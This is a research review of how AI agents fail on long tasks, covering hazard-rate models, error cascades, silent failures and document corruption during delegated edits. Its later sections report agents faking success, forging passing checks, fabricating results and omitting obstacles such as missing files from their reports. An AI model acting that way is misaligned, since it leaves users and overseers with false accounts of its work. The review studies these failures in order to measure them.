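| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 2 seconds |

Ord reports that the fitted Weibull curve's 99% horizon was a twentieth of the log-logistic's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull as more plausible in advance but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't report 99% horizons. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

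### Easy and hard tasks

A falling curve-level hazard rate has another explanation, which Ord had raised in a footnote in 2025. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure per human minute, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Within each task, the hazard rate never changes. Now suppose that a researcher pools the results without knowing which tasks are which:

| Length of task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Pooled success |
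|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 90% | 35% | 63% |
| 20 minutes | 82% | 12% | 47% |
| 30 minutes | 74% | 4% | 39% |

Pooled success falls by 37% over the first ten minutes, by 25% over the next ten and by 17% over the ten after that. The decline slows because agents have already failed most of the hard tasks and the remaining successes come mainly from easy ones, not because agents become more reliable as they work.

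In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates. A Weibull fit with k = 0.6 shows only that k within tasks is at least 0.6, so the hazard rate within a task could be falling, constant or rising. In one simulation, Zhao kept the hazard rate constant within tasks and varied their difficulty, and the usual fit gave k = 0.53, below the 0.6 to 0.9 that Hamilton found for leading models. Testing more tasks would not resolve this ambiguity, which would remain even if researchers knew the curve perfectly. Hamilton's value for humans may reflect a similar mixture, since the people METR timed surely differed in ability.

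Repeated runs of the same task can show how much tasks differ in difficulty, because two runs agree more often when difficulty varies. In the example, the chance that two runs of a ten-minute task both succeed is 47%, averaged over easy and hard tasks. If all ten-minute tasks were equally difficult, it would be 0.63 squared, or about 40%.

It also shows whether the hazard rate changes during a task. The 47% is exactly the pooled success rate for a single run of a twenty-minute task. With a constant hazard rate, two ten-minute runs carry the same total risk as one twenty-minute run at the same difficulty. If the hazard rate fell during a task, the second ten minutes would be safer than the first, and a single run would have to be more than twice as long as each short run to match the pair's total risk. If the rate rose, the single run could match that risk at less than twice the length. In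 Zhao's model, it would have to be 2^(1/k) times as long.

METR's data clearly contain a mixture of tasks that an agent reliably completes and tasks that it reliably fails. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

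When Zhao estimated k from these repeated runs, the evidence for a falling hazard rate disappeared. None of the main analyses gave a confidence interval entirely within the range for a falling rate. The estimates for the leading models suggested a rising rate instead. GPT-5's factor was between 1.2 and 1.4, depending on the version of the data and the runs compared, whereas a constant hazard rate would give 2. Zhao also cites a preprint by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the 50% horizon becomes 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter if four runs must all succeed. A constant hazard rate within tasks would make it four times shorter.

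These estimates of k could be too high, because runs that METR launched together might have shared an outage and so agreed for reasons unrelated to the task. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis with runs from different batches. All five leading models in METR's older data still had rising hazard rates, but only three of the five that Zhao could test in the newer data did. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had actually timed, none of ten leading models in the newer data had an interval entirely in the range that indicates a rising hazard rate. The repeated runs are therefore stronger evidence against a falling hazard rate than for a rising one.

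### The same steps in a longer task

All these estimates assume that the first ten minutes of a two-hour task are as hard as a whole ten-minute task. If they aren't, k doesn't describe what happens within a task. A two-hour coding task may come with a longer specification and more files, so an agent could be more likely to go wrong in the first ten minutes than in a ten-minute task. Success would then fall quickly with length even if the hazard rate stayed constant within every task.

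METR's data can't distinguish between these possibilities, because each task has only one length and METR scores only the final result. Zhao proves that if success falls with length, one can always fit a single survival curve to the results, as if every short task were the opening of a longer one. If that assumption is false, no statistical method can detect it from final scores alone. To test it, researchers have to use tasks that begin the same way and record whether each run is still correct at a fixed point.

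Zhao did this with arithmetic problems that each give a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step, the model multiplies the current value by the next number in one list and adds the next number in the other. Each 24-step problem is the first half of a 48-step problem, so the first 24 answers should be equally easy in both. Zhao ran four experiments and wrote down the predictions and planned analyses before each, though the evidence for that timing is Zhao's own dated records, not an outside registry. Each experiment used 100 new problems, with eight runs at each length.

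In the pilot, the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there. When the problem continued to step 48, the model got those same 24 steps right in 573 of 800 runs, a drop of 15.5 percentage points. The drop was 14.0 and 12.8 points in a replication that used two settings for the model's random sampling, and 9.5 points in a third experiment. In the fourth, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b was 31.5 points less accurate on the first 48 steps when the problem had 96 steps instead of 48. Some of its long runs gave no readable answer, and Zhao counted these as failures. Even if all of them had been correct on the first 48 steps, the drop would have been at least 22.8 points.

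The third experiment also tested why accuracy falls on longer problems, which have longer lists in the prompt and require more answers. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the long lists but asked for only the first 24 values. The longer lists lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for more values lowered it by 1.3 points, too little to distinguish from zero. An extra sentence in some of the prompts seemed to raise accuracy by 3.3 points, which brings the total loss back to 9.5. For gpt-oss-20b, longer lists lowered accuracy by 16.9 points and asking for more values lowered it by another 11.4. This split is imperfect because the comparison that changed the number of requested values also changed the extra sentence.

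The effect also appeared when the steps were independent. When Zhao wrote out each calculation in full, so that no answer depended on the one before, Qwen3-8B got all 24 right in 99.9% of runs. Accuracy on those 24 still fell by 3.6 points when the prompt contained 48 calculations. This counts against the simplest version of the multiplication argument, in which each step has its own fixed error rate and length matters only because it adds steps.

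Zhao's data also allow a direct test of p^n within a single run. If the chance of error at each step is constant, a model that gets the first 24 steps right with probability q should get all 48 right with probability q². In the pilot, the share of runs with all 48 steps correct averaged 49.5 percentage points below q² across the problems. For gpt-oss-20b at 96 steps, the gap was 13.2 points. Both halves come from the same runs, so this comparison doesn't depend on how hard a short task is. For at least some of the problems, the risk of error grew during the run, so p^n overestimated the success rate.

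The experiments differ greatly from real agent work, since both models are small and the problems involve no tools. Nobody has measured whether the openings of long agent tasks are harder than short tasks. Zhao does show that a model can get worse at a step it could already do because the step is part of a longer problem. The pattern in METR's data could therefore come from rising risk within tasks, from harder openings, or from both.

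When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a fresh problem, starting from the correct value at step 24, its error rates returned to roughly those of a short problem. This suggests dividing long tasks into shorter ones, but that works only if something outside the model can supply or confirm the correct intermediate value. The task must also be easy to split. METR deliberately leaves out work that splits easily, such as a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems, which it counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

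### What the formula is still good for

The formula is a poor way to predict an agent's success on a long task from its accuracy on short ones, or its 99% horizon from its 50% horizon. It is more useful for setting an error budget. Suppose an operator wants a task of 100 steps to succeed 99% of the time. If each step leaves a lasting mistake in no more than one run in 10,000, then at most 100 runs in 10,000, or 1%, can contain one. This holds even if the mistakes cluster, because the chance that at least one step leaves a mistake is never more than the sum of the chances for each step. The steps can have different error rates, as long as those rates add up to 1% or less. A verifier that catches some of the mistakes lowers the rate of lasting ones, which a later section works out. Given Zhao's experiments, though, the operator should measure each step's error rate within the full task, not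 on the step alone.

Operators can also use the formula as a baseline for their own records. If 80% of runs are still correct at step 50, a constant hazard rate predicts that 64% will be correct at step 100. A figure well below 64% is good evidence that the later steps are riskier, at least on some tasks, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can only raise the figure. A figure above 64% could mean that the agent becomes less likely to make errors as it goes, or just that some of the tasks were easy from the start.

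The assumption of independence is easiest to defend when n counts separate runs on randomly chosen tasks instead of steps within a run. An agent that succeeds on 99% of such tasks has about a 5% chance (0.99^299) of succeeding on 299 in a row. An operator who wants to show with 95% confidence that an agent is more than 99% reliable therefore needs about 300 consecutive runs without a failure. Showing that it is more than 99.9% reliable takes about 3,000.

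## How one mistake leads to the next

In the airline run that went wrong, the agent overlooked a flight date, offered the customer a cancellation and then called the cancellation tool. The offer and the tool call were reasonable given the agent's mistaken assumption that nobody had flown yet, so reading the date correctly would have prevented all three mistakes.

The first mistake in a run is the earliest step that was wrong given the evidence available at the time, so a sensible guess that turns out badly doesn't count. A root fault is a new mistake, like misreading the date, while an inherited fault, like offering the cancellation, follows from an earlier one. Recovery means solving the task despite a mistake. This is a stricter standard than that of Duan and colleagues, who counted repairs of single errors.

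### Where runs go wrong

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) traced mistakes through 2,518 runs: 1,851 on tasks in a Linux terminal, 565 on reported problems in real software projects and 102 on analyses of biological data. They call the terminal tasks "computer use", which more often means clicking through a graphical screen, as Duan and colleagues' agents did. The study dates from September 2026, but the software and terminal runs came from 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

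A step counted as wrong if it committed the agent to something (just reading a file did not), was wrong given what the agent knew at that point, and led away from any path that could still solve the task, though a later step might undo the damage. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in every run, and a third settled disagreements. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the two scored 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first one occurred. For the software and terminal runs, the researchers also had a label for every step. Language models then sorted the mistakes by type and judged which were root faults. Two such judges agreed less well on which were root faults (0.64), so the shares of root and inherited faults are approximate.

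About 1,120 runs contained a mistake, and in 69.5% of those the agent never solved the task. This average is a poor guide to any one type of task, because after a first mistake agents still solved 72% of the software tasks but only 19% of the terminal tasks. Terminal runs weigh most in the average because they made up about three-quarters of the runs with a mistake.

Reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetition, made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. A long series of rejected commands may therefore result from a false belief several steps earlier. The share of mistakes that were root faults fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third, as one would expect if mistakes cause further mistakes.

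Rahman and colleagues describe a "failure signature" in which an agent makes a mistake, never notices it, carries on and fails. Among runs with a mistake, the agent never noticed it in 38.5% and carried on in 72.6%, but the full signature occurred in only 13.7%.

In another 588 failed runs, the annotators marked no step as wrong. These runs account for 43% of all failures and half of the failures in software work. Rahman and colleagues think they fail gradually, through several weak decisions, which would leave no single mistake to correct. That is plausible, but the labels would look the same if the annotators had missed a subtle mistake, or if the agent had worked sensibly but run out of steps.

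### A two-state example

Mistakes cluster strongly within runs. In software work, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step, and 40.4% after a wrong one. In terminal work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

A simple model shows what this does to a whole run. Suppose that the chance of a wrong step depends only on whether the previous step was wrong, and use the software figures. In the long run, the share of wrong steps, w, has to satisfy

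w = 0.030 × (1 − w) + 0.404 × w,

which gives w = 0.030/0.626, or about 4.8%. (The actual share was 4.3%, or 737 of 17,117 steps.) The average software run had 28 steps. If a run starts in the correct state, the chance that all 28 steps are correct is 0.970^28, or about 43%. If the same 4.8% of errors fell independently, it would be 0.952^28, or about 25%.

The total number of errors is about the same whether they are clustered or independent, but clustered errors fall in fewer runs. Multiplying the average per-step success rate across all steps assumes that errors are independent, so it makes long tasks look less reliable than they are. However, an agent that has just made an error has a two-in-five chance of making another on its next step.

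Mistakes were even more clustered in the real runs than the model predicts. In software work, 54% of runs had no wrong step. The model predicts a 17% chance that a terminal run of average length, 33 steps, has no wrong step, but 55% of actual terminal runs had none. Differences in run length explain part of this gap. The rest suggests that the model resets the risk of error too soon, since it does so after a single correct step. Terminal runs with any mistakes had 7.5 on average. Either those runs were on harder tasks from the start, or the first mistake did damage that lasted through later correct steps.

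### Recovering without noticing

Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved most of the tasks. Terminal agents usually noticed the mistake but still failed. Rahman and colleagues attribute this difference to the feedback available in each setting. Software projects come with tests, so a failing test reveals a mistake the agent missed, and a passing test confirms the repair. Terminal tasks provide less feedback, so an agent may know that something is wrong but be unable to tell whether its next attempt has fixed it.

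An agent can therefore recover without ever understanding what it did wrong. It edits the code, a test fails, it edits again and the test passes. Duan and colleagues saw something similar on web and desktop tasks, where 172 of the 725 repairs came without any visible sign that the agent had recognised the error. In Rahman and colleagues' data, noticing made almost no difference within each kind of work. Software agents recovered in 76% of cases whether or not they had noticed the mistake, and terminal agents in 18% of cases if they had and 16% if they had not. (The software figure is a little above the overall 72%, so this comparison must cover a slightly different set of runs.)

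This fits the explanation, but it could also be that mistakes in terminal tasks are harder to fix. In the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues published as a benchmark, the median first mistake came at about step 7 in terminal tasks and step 14 in software tasks, although the runs were of similar length. Flawed terminal runs also contained more than twice as many wrong steps as flawed software runs. The researchers didn't test the explanation directly by giving one agent the same tasks with and without the project's tests. They call their results on recovery and on differences between fields "directional".

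The poor recovery rate may not carry over to agents that work through a graphical screen. By Duan and colleagues' figures, these agents repaired 55% of their errors on desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks. These rates count repaired errors rather than solved tasks, so they don't contradict the 19%, but they do show that these agents can often get past a mistake.

### Changing the history

A hard task could produce a cluster of errors and a failed run even if none of the errors affected any other, so clusters don't prove that one error causes the next. To test whether it does, researchers have to keep the task the same and change only what the model sees of its earlier steps.

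*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can carry out a plan when the prompt supplies both the plan and the knowledge it needs. The knowledge is a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the prompt tells the model which word to look up, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and reports the new total. If "doubt" is −64 and "alone" is 46, the correct replies are −64 and then −18.

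In the main experiment, seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answered without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues marked a turn correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. The fall therefore means that the models made new errors more often.

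To separate the effect of input length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, which is the effect of length. As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell further. The researchers call this self-conditioning: a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its input contains its own earlier mistakes. They suggest that this happens because training rewards a model for continuing a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of errors is another error.

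Larger models lasted many more turns, but size did not remove self-conditioning. The largest models tested this way (DeepSeek-V3 from late 2024, and Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B from 2025) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was error-free, but their accuracy dropped as the researchers added errors to it.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect of earlier mistakes in at least the Qwen3 family. In thinking mode, which reinforcement learning had trained to reason first, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Asking Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect. The difference may have come from the training, or from the fact that the thinking models' earlier reasoning was no longer in the input. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers at once with at least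 80% accuracy, whereas DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, answering directly, could add at most six.

Later experiments support self-conditioning but cast doubt on reasoning as a general fix. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put wrong answers into conversations, either as the model's own earlier replies or as the user's suggestions. The performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 38% on mathematics and 40% on coding, although Gemini could reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering. In smaller models, the damage grew as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. Unlike in Sinha and colleagues' test, the model faces the same question again, so it can fail just by repeating the wrong answer already in the conversation. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), thinking models recovered from a detected failure two to three times as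 often as ordinary models on some step-by-step problems, but less often on another test, LogiQA2.

Copying may explain part of the effect in agents. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how likely six very small models were to repeat a tool call that had just failed. Among four candidate calls, the failed one had a probability of 0.06 before the attempt and 0.54 once the call and its error message were in the input. Most of the increase (83%) remained when a neutral message replaced the error message, so most of it came from the text of the call, not from a misunderstanding of the error. Copying weakened with model size, and the largest model tested had 1.7 billion parameters, so copying may matter much less in the models that firms use as agents.

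### Mistakes that outlast the step

Self-conditioning concerns new errors, but a model can also keep using an old wrong value. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, keep a simple ledger and number each record as it came in. Without any tampering, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then altered one of its past replies so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message began with a reminder of the true count, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

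Agents also leave mistakes in databases and files, and deleting a mistake from the agent's history doesn't correct it there. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, 2026) stopped 319 runs just after an agent filling in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, had entered a wrong value. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue each run from different versions of the history, and scored the next two or three entries that still needed a correct value, usually including the wrong one.

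In one version, a note identified the mistake and gave the correct value. The models got 66% of the entries right, compared with 51% after a note of the same length with no useful content. In another, the researchers rewrote the history to show the agent entering the correct value, but left the wrong value in the grid. The score fell to 44%, from 50% with the original history. Both inputs contained the correct value, but the rewritten history gave the models no reason to fix the grid.

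In a second experiment, which used a simulated set of everyday apps, the researchers controlled whether a database change had happened and whether the agent's record showed success or failure. When the change had not happened, the agent solved 28% of tasks if the record showed success and 45% if it showed failure. When the change had happened, a record of success raised the share from 38% to 49%. Sinha and colleagues had found that hiding older turns from the model helped with running totals, but a record of mistakes can be worth keeping when an agent acts on the outside world, because the mistakes may still need fixing.

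### How much of the clustering is causal?

The best estimate of how much past failures hurt an agent comes from Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*. They ran Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The model solved 40.1% of tasks in runs with no failed actions, and 6.7% in runs where failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the history. Past failures may not explain the whole gap, because hard tasks may cause both the failed actions and the failed runs.

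The researchers then paused runs partway through and inserted one to three failed actions that changed nothing in the simulated house. The agent resumed from the same situation with the same number of actions left. Three failed actions lowered the success rate by 8.2 to 8.8 points, compared with 5.6 to 5.9 points for three neutral entries of the same length. Across all versions of the test, failures lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did.

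Past failures therefore do have an effect, but it is small next to the 33-point gap. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since the worst natural runs probably contained many more than three failed actions. The inserted failures also left the house unchanged, so they don't cover the kind of damage that Pakhomov and colleagues studied.

The same caution applies to the jump from 3.0% to 40.4% in Rahman and colleagues' software runs. Some of it is surely causal, because models carry wrong values forward and make more new errors after seeing earlier ones. But hard tasks probably account for a good part of it, and observed runs alone can't show how much, so the ratio shouldn't be read as the effect of a single error.

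## Failures that look like success

The agent that renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" was supposed to ask a colleague of that name about a code repository. It could have looked Turner up in the chat program's directory. Instead it sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and reported for 81 rounds that it was waiting for a reply. It was also meant to copy the repository and start a server, but the run ended with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

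In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues point out that no single step in this run is a familiar kind of model error. Two of the results the agent received contained evidence of what had gone wrong, but the agent never acted on it. Someone who read only the agent's messages would have concluded that Alex Turner was slow to answer.

### What makes a failure silent

A silent failure is a failed run that ends with no visible sign of failure. The renamed-account run was partly silent. Anyone could see that no server was running, but not that the agent had asked the wrong person or changed the user directory. The airline run that ended in an improper refund was completely silent, because the customer got a confirmation and the database recorded an ordinary cancellation.

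The term describes only what an observer can see at the end, so it covers both accurate and inaccurate reports. Suppose the airline agent writes, "I have cancelled your booking and your refund is on its way." If it misread the flight date and then cancelled the booking, this is an honest wrong answer, because the message correctly describes what the agent did. If it never called the cancellation tool, the result is fabricated. The agent may also have relied on the customer's travel insurance to justify the cancellation, even though the insurance lookup had timed out. The message is then true but omits the failed lookup, which the airline would want to know about.

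Any of these can make a failure silent, but they can also occur without a silent failure. An honest wrong answer isn't silent if a test fails immediately afterwards, and an agent can fabricate part of its report in a run that a benchmark scores as solved. They also require different checks. Comparing the message with the log of tool calls will reveal the invented cancellation and the missing timeout, but not the misread date, because the message and the log agree. To find that error, the checker has to compare the flight date with the current date again.

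### How often the last step looks right

Rahman and colleagues call a failed run silent if their annotators marked its last step as correct. By that definition, 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs were silent.

The definition of a silent failure is looser than it sounds. Reading a file never counted as a wrong step, so a failed run that stopped there ended on a correct step by default. So did the roughly 43% of failed runs in which the annotators marked no step as wrong. Without those runs, the silent share falls from 84.1% to roughly 70%. An agent that ran out of steps halfway through a sensible repair would also count as silent, although nobody would mistake an unfinished repair for a success. The 84.1% figure is good evidence that inspecting the last step is a poor way to find failures, but it doesn't show that five in six failed runs would pass for successful ones.

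Agents seldom notice their own mistakes without a warning. Those that noticed their first mistake had usually just received an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. Many of the errors late in a run were agents checking their work incorrectly or declaring the job done when it wasn't.

### Evidence that nobody used

A failure that is invisible at the end of a run can still have left plenty of evidence earlier on. Wang and colleagues looked for such evidence in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Of these runs, 29 came from Magentic-One, where a lead agent called the orchestrator directs others that browse the web, read files and write code. Another 59 came from CaptainAgent, where a manager assembles a group of agents with expert roles, and the remaining seven came from a smaller collection. For each run, a separate instance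 of Anthropic's model Claude read the whole trajectory and filled in a form with 38 fields. The fields covered where the earliest fault that led to the failure entered, whether anything contradicted it, whether anyone noticed, and which controls could have caught it.

Faults entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the 88 runs from the two main systems. The median gap between the fault and the wrong output, or the end of the run, was 5.5 steps. As a share of the run's length, the median gap was about two-thirds. In 42% of all 95 runs, the fault was a bad decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, and in 11% it misread or dropped a result.

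In 68 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the run failed. In 32 of those, the evidence was already there when the mistake occurred. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 of the 68 runs. In 41, it was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in another 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. Together, these two groups make up 60 of the 68 runs (88%). In one of the 19, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

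Noticing a problem didn't help much either. In 29 runs an agent or a tool flagged a problem, and in 34 runs there was some response, usually a retry or a new plan. No response fully removed the wrong belief or value, and only four removed part of it. Typically, Magentic-One's orchestrator would notice that the team was going in circles and order a new plan. The new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form.

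The study's design makes any result other than zero successes very unlikely. It covers only failed runs, and for each it records the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure, so a mistake that an agent had fully repaired would not qualify. In 11 runs, the annotator placed the fault later than an existing human label did, and in most of these the human had marked a real error that the agents later fixed.

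Selection affects the 88% too. Many runs in which an agent read the evidence and corrected itself presumably succeeded, so they never entered the sample. The figure therefore describes failed runs and can't tell us how often agents ignore evidence in general. (Duan and colleagues' agents, whose runs were not all failures, repaired about half of their errors.)

The two main systems also failed in different ways. 90% of Magentic-One's runs contained contradicting evidence, and they rarely began with a fabrication (7%, compared with 39% of CaptainAgent's shorter runs). In a fifth of CaptainAgent's runs, the fault was present from the start, generally because the manager had passed on a garbled or substituted task, so the experts answered a question the user had not asked.

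Some silent failures involve no misreporting by any agent. In 25 runs, all of them Magentic-One runs, a call by the orchestrator crashed on a content filter, and the harness then printed its own final answer. But human labelers blamed a different agent in 21 of these runs, mostly the one browsing the web.

### Which controls would have reached the fault

Claude also judged which controls would have detected the fault and been able to act on it, and which of them was the most direct. The table leaves out two controls that would have reached fewer than five runs each.

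| Control | Runs it would have reached (of 95) | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 70 | 11 |
| Task terms and limits fixed at the start | 64 | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment again | 41 | 17 |
| Rules for stalled runs and for stopping | 38 | 14 |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
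| Rules enforced on actions during the run | 30 | 3 |
| Tests | 20 | 8 |
| Rules for coordination between agents | 18 | 4 |

Requiring a source for every stored fact was most often the direct remedy because it would have stopped many of the fabrications. In some runs with fabrications, an agent gave a tool a placeholder instead of a real access key or file path, and the tool reported success. A rule requiring sources would reject an unsourced fact even if no one found it suspicious.

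Restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the remaining four, the fault had spread to state shared by several agents, which a local restore does not change. Even in the 35 runs, something else would have had to detect the fault and work out how far back to go, because a checkpoint is only a saved copy of the agent's state. This is presumably why checkpoints, one of the two controls missing from the table, would have reached only one run on their own.

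All of these figures are judgements about what would have worked, because Wang and colleagues did not rerun any agent with a control in place. The 70 runs credited to an independent judge deserve the most caution. The annotator was itself a language model reading each run from outside, and it already knew that the run had failed. A judge working during a run would not know that. It would also reject some correct work, and a sample with no successful runs can't show how much.

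No person checked a sample of the annotations either, and Wang and colleagues expect that a human check would change some of the labels for the kind of fault. The best outside support comes from existing human labels for 88 of the runs, which mark the "decisive" mistake in each. Claude's starting point fell within one step of that mistake in 59% of them. Agreement was 66% on the short CaptainAgent runs but 45% on the longer Magentic-One runs, so the annotations are less certain for longer runs, which matter most here. The two labels also mean slightly different things, since a wrong assumption can enter a plan before the step that acts on it. Claude's starting point came before the human label in 37 runs.

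### Damage that builds up in a document

Most of the tasks in that study ended in a short answer, which someone can look up. A long document is harder to check. If an agent reorganises a ledger and changes one amount, the person who delegated the job may never find out, since they delegated it partly to avoid going through every line.

At Microsoft, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this kind of damage in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. To avoid the expense of writing out the correct result of every edit, they had models make a change and then reverse it. In one example, a model splits the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit, into separate files by type of expense. Then, in a fresh session, it merges those files back into one ledger in date order. If it does both edits correctly, the result matches the original.

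The researchers chained ten of these round trips, 20 edits in all, each starting from the previous one's output. They tested 19 models on 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. For each field, a program broke the documents into their parts and compared those. In a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, while changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot, so a score of 75% doesn't mean that a quarter of the words are wrong.

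| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a drop of 10 points or more in one round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96% |

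The three strongest models lost 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 was 50%. Results depended heavily on the field. Seventeen of the models kept Python code essentially intact, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 98% or above in only 11 of the 52 fields.

About 80% of the total damage came from sudden large drops, in which a model that had kept a document nearly perfect through some round trips lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. The averages make this damage look gradual. A user who checks only a few edits could easily miss the one that did the harm. Weaker models mostly deleted content, and a reader may notice that a file has shrunk. The strongest models mostly left the content in place but introduced errors into it.

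Short tests did not reliably predict performance on long ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20. When Laban and colleagues extended the chain to 100 edits, scores kept falling, and GPT-5.4 ended below 60%. But the losses slowed. GPT-5.4 scored 71.5% after ten round trips, whereas it would have scored 56% if every round trip had preserved the same share as the first. Averaging over easy and hard documents can produce this slowdown by itself, just as pooling easy and hard tasks makes the hazard rate appear to fall.

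Final scores were lower on larger documents. GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000. The prompts also contained files on the same topic that the edits did not require. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score in the main test from 71.5% to 77.8%.

In that main test, the models had no tools and wrote out new versions of the documents in one reply, so they were not working as agents. Laban and colleagues then gave four GPT models a simple harness that let them read files, write files and run code. All four did worse, by 6 points on average and by 3 for GPT-5.4, even though an agent can change a single line without retyping the rest. The agents took in two to nearly five times as much text as they had without tools, and they wrote out files directly more often than they used code to edit them. GPT-5.4 used code much more than GPT-4.1 did, and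 its score fell less.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published after the paper drew attention, clarifies the paper's claims. It describes the benchmark as a stress test with limited human intervention between edits. The measure of corruption does not cover whether a model completed the task or satisfied the user. *Further Notes* gives the loss for strong models as roughly 19% to 34%, and for Python as under 1%. It also says the simple harness does not represent commercial systems, which can limit the damage with verification loops and specialised tools.

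The point about the harness is fair, and testing four models in one basic loop can't settle whether tools help. But the study did not test the commercial safeguards either, so it offers no evidence of how much of the damage they prevent. Half of the edits are reversals, which users seldom request, and some of the damage must come from those, but the scores also miss any poor edit that the reversal happens to undo. The scores are more useful for comparing models and conditions than for predicting how much of a particular office's paperwork will go wrong. They will probably date quickly, since the final score was 14.7% for the tested version of GPT-4o and 71.5% for the tested version of GPT-5.4, which is 16 months newer.

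### Faked results and missing obstacles

An agent that damages a document in this way may still be reporting its work honestly. Sometimes, though, the agent's trajectory clearly shows a problem that its report omits.

Rahman and colleagues found agents faking success by writing mock solutions, simulating a finished run or forging a passing check. These mistakes fitted none of the 88 categories the researchers had drawn up in advance. In one run that the benchmark scored as solved, the agent made up a result instead of computing it. Such fakes were most common in open-ended, science-style tasks with no automatic check to expose them. Benchmarks may therefore overstate success most on tasks where a wrong result is hardest to spot.

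An agent can also mislead the user in a less blatant way, by leaving something out. Suppose it has to reconcile the March and April invoices, finds that the March file is missing, reconciles April and reports that the totals match. Its figures are right, but the user will believe that both months are done.

In November 2026, OpenAI found more omissions of this sort in two new models. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Two tests are limited evidence, but the result counts against the assumption that honest reporting improves automatically as models become more capable.

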